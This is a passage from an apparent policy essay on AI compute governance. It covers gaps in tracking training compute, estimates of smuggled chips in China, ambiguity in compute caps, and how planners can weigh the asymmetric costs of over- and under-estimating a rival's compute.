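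Monitors could miss a 10^26 run if they failed to track even a small amount of compute. 15,000 Blackwell chips, equal to about 38,000 H100e, could do such a run in 90 days. They need about 31 MW of IT power, less than a third of the size at which Epoch AI normally includes a US site in its database. That database covers under half of the world's AI compute. If monitors tracked 99% of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, the remaining 1% could still do five such runs at once.

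Smuggled chips alone exceed that margin. ChinaTalk estimates that China has 452,000 H100e of smuggled chips, with a range of 193,500 to 1,345,000. News of a single plot to sell $2.6 billion worth of NVIDIA chips to China raised the estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. One large training run would be difficult because the chips are probably scattered and NVIDIA would not repair them, but a run of 10^26 operations would need only about a twelfth of them.

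The same reader of the ChinaTalk article cited a government speech that put China's AI compute at 1.59 × 10^21 operations per second at the end of 2025. That equals 1.6 million H100s if the speech counted 16-bit operations, which is close to ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million for chips inside China, but only 0.8 million if it counted 8-bit operations. An agreement that capped compute without specifying the number format would therefore leave room to dispute a country's total by a factor of two.

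Better records would narrow these ranges more than better forecasting would. ChinaTalk asked the four largest US cloud companies how much of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none gave a figure. It recommends requiring cloud companies to identify their customers. Chip sales are a good starting point for such records, but TSMC unknowingly supplied Huawei, so even the largest manufacturer can lose track of who is buying.

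### Unequal costs

A utility that plans for too many data centers builds power plants and lines that sit partly idle. Its other customers may have to pay for them, though later growth may use the spare capacity. If the utility plans for too few, data centers open late or run on their own generators.

Underestimating future compute leaves lawmakers less time to prepare safety rules. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, more than four years later. Compute that grows 2.5-fold a year increases about 50-fold in that time. At that rate, if a projection is too low by a factor of four, a given level of compute arrives a year and a half earlier than lawmakers planned for, which is about a third of the time it took to put the EU's rules in place.

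Planners can allow for such differences by choosing a different point in the same forecast. If an estimate that is too low does *k* times as much harm as one that is too high by the same amount, planners minimize the average harm by using the value that the true figure has a *k* ÷ (*k* + 1) chance of falling below. The next table applies this rule to ChinaTalk's range for China's compute, using invented values of *k* and assuming a smooth distribution.

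| Relative cost of errors | Chance that the true value is lower | China's compute to plan for |
|---|---|---|
| An overcount costs 4 times as much | 20% | 2.2 million H100e |
| Equal | 50% | 2.8 million |
| An undercount costs 4 times as much | 80% | 3.7 million |
| An undercount costs 19 times as much | 95% | 4.8 million |

A power planner and a treaty inspector can therefore accept the same evidence and reasonably plan for amounts that differ twofold.

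The main objection to planning for the high figure is that inflated forecasts can justify racing. A government that believes its rival is about to catch up has a reason to build faster, weaken its own safety rules or refuse a pause. The H200 decision shows this risk is real, because an overcount of Huawei's output helped justify sending more compute to China. The engineer quoted by Li expects China to have 30% of the world's computing capacity by 2030. An official who mistook that for AI compute would expect China's share, measured in H100e, to be six times what it is now.

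The objection is strongest when officials use the high figure to describe a rival's strength. An inspector who uses it to decide how many sites to search isn't describing the rival's strength, and a search that finds nothing does little harm. Governments could reduce the danger by publishing the middle estimate with its range and using the upper end only to plan inspections. In Huawei's case, even the upper end gives little support for racing, because at the extremes of Epoch AI's intervals, Huawei produces 6% as much compute as NVIDIA in 2026.
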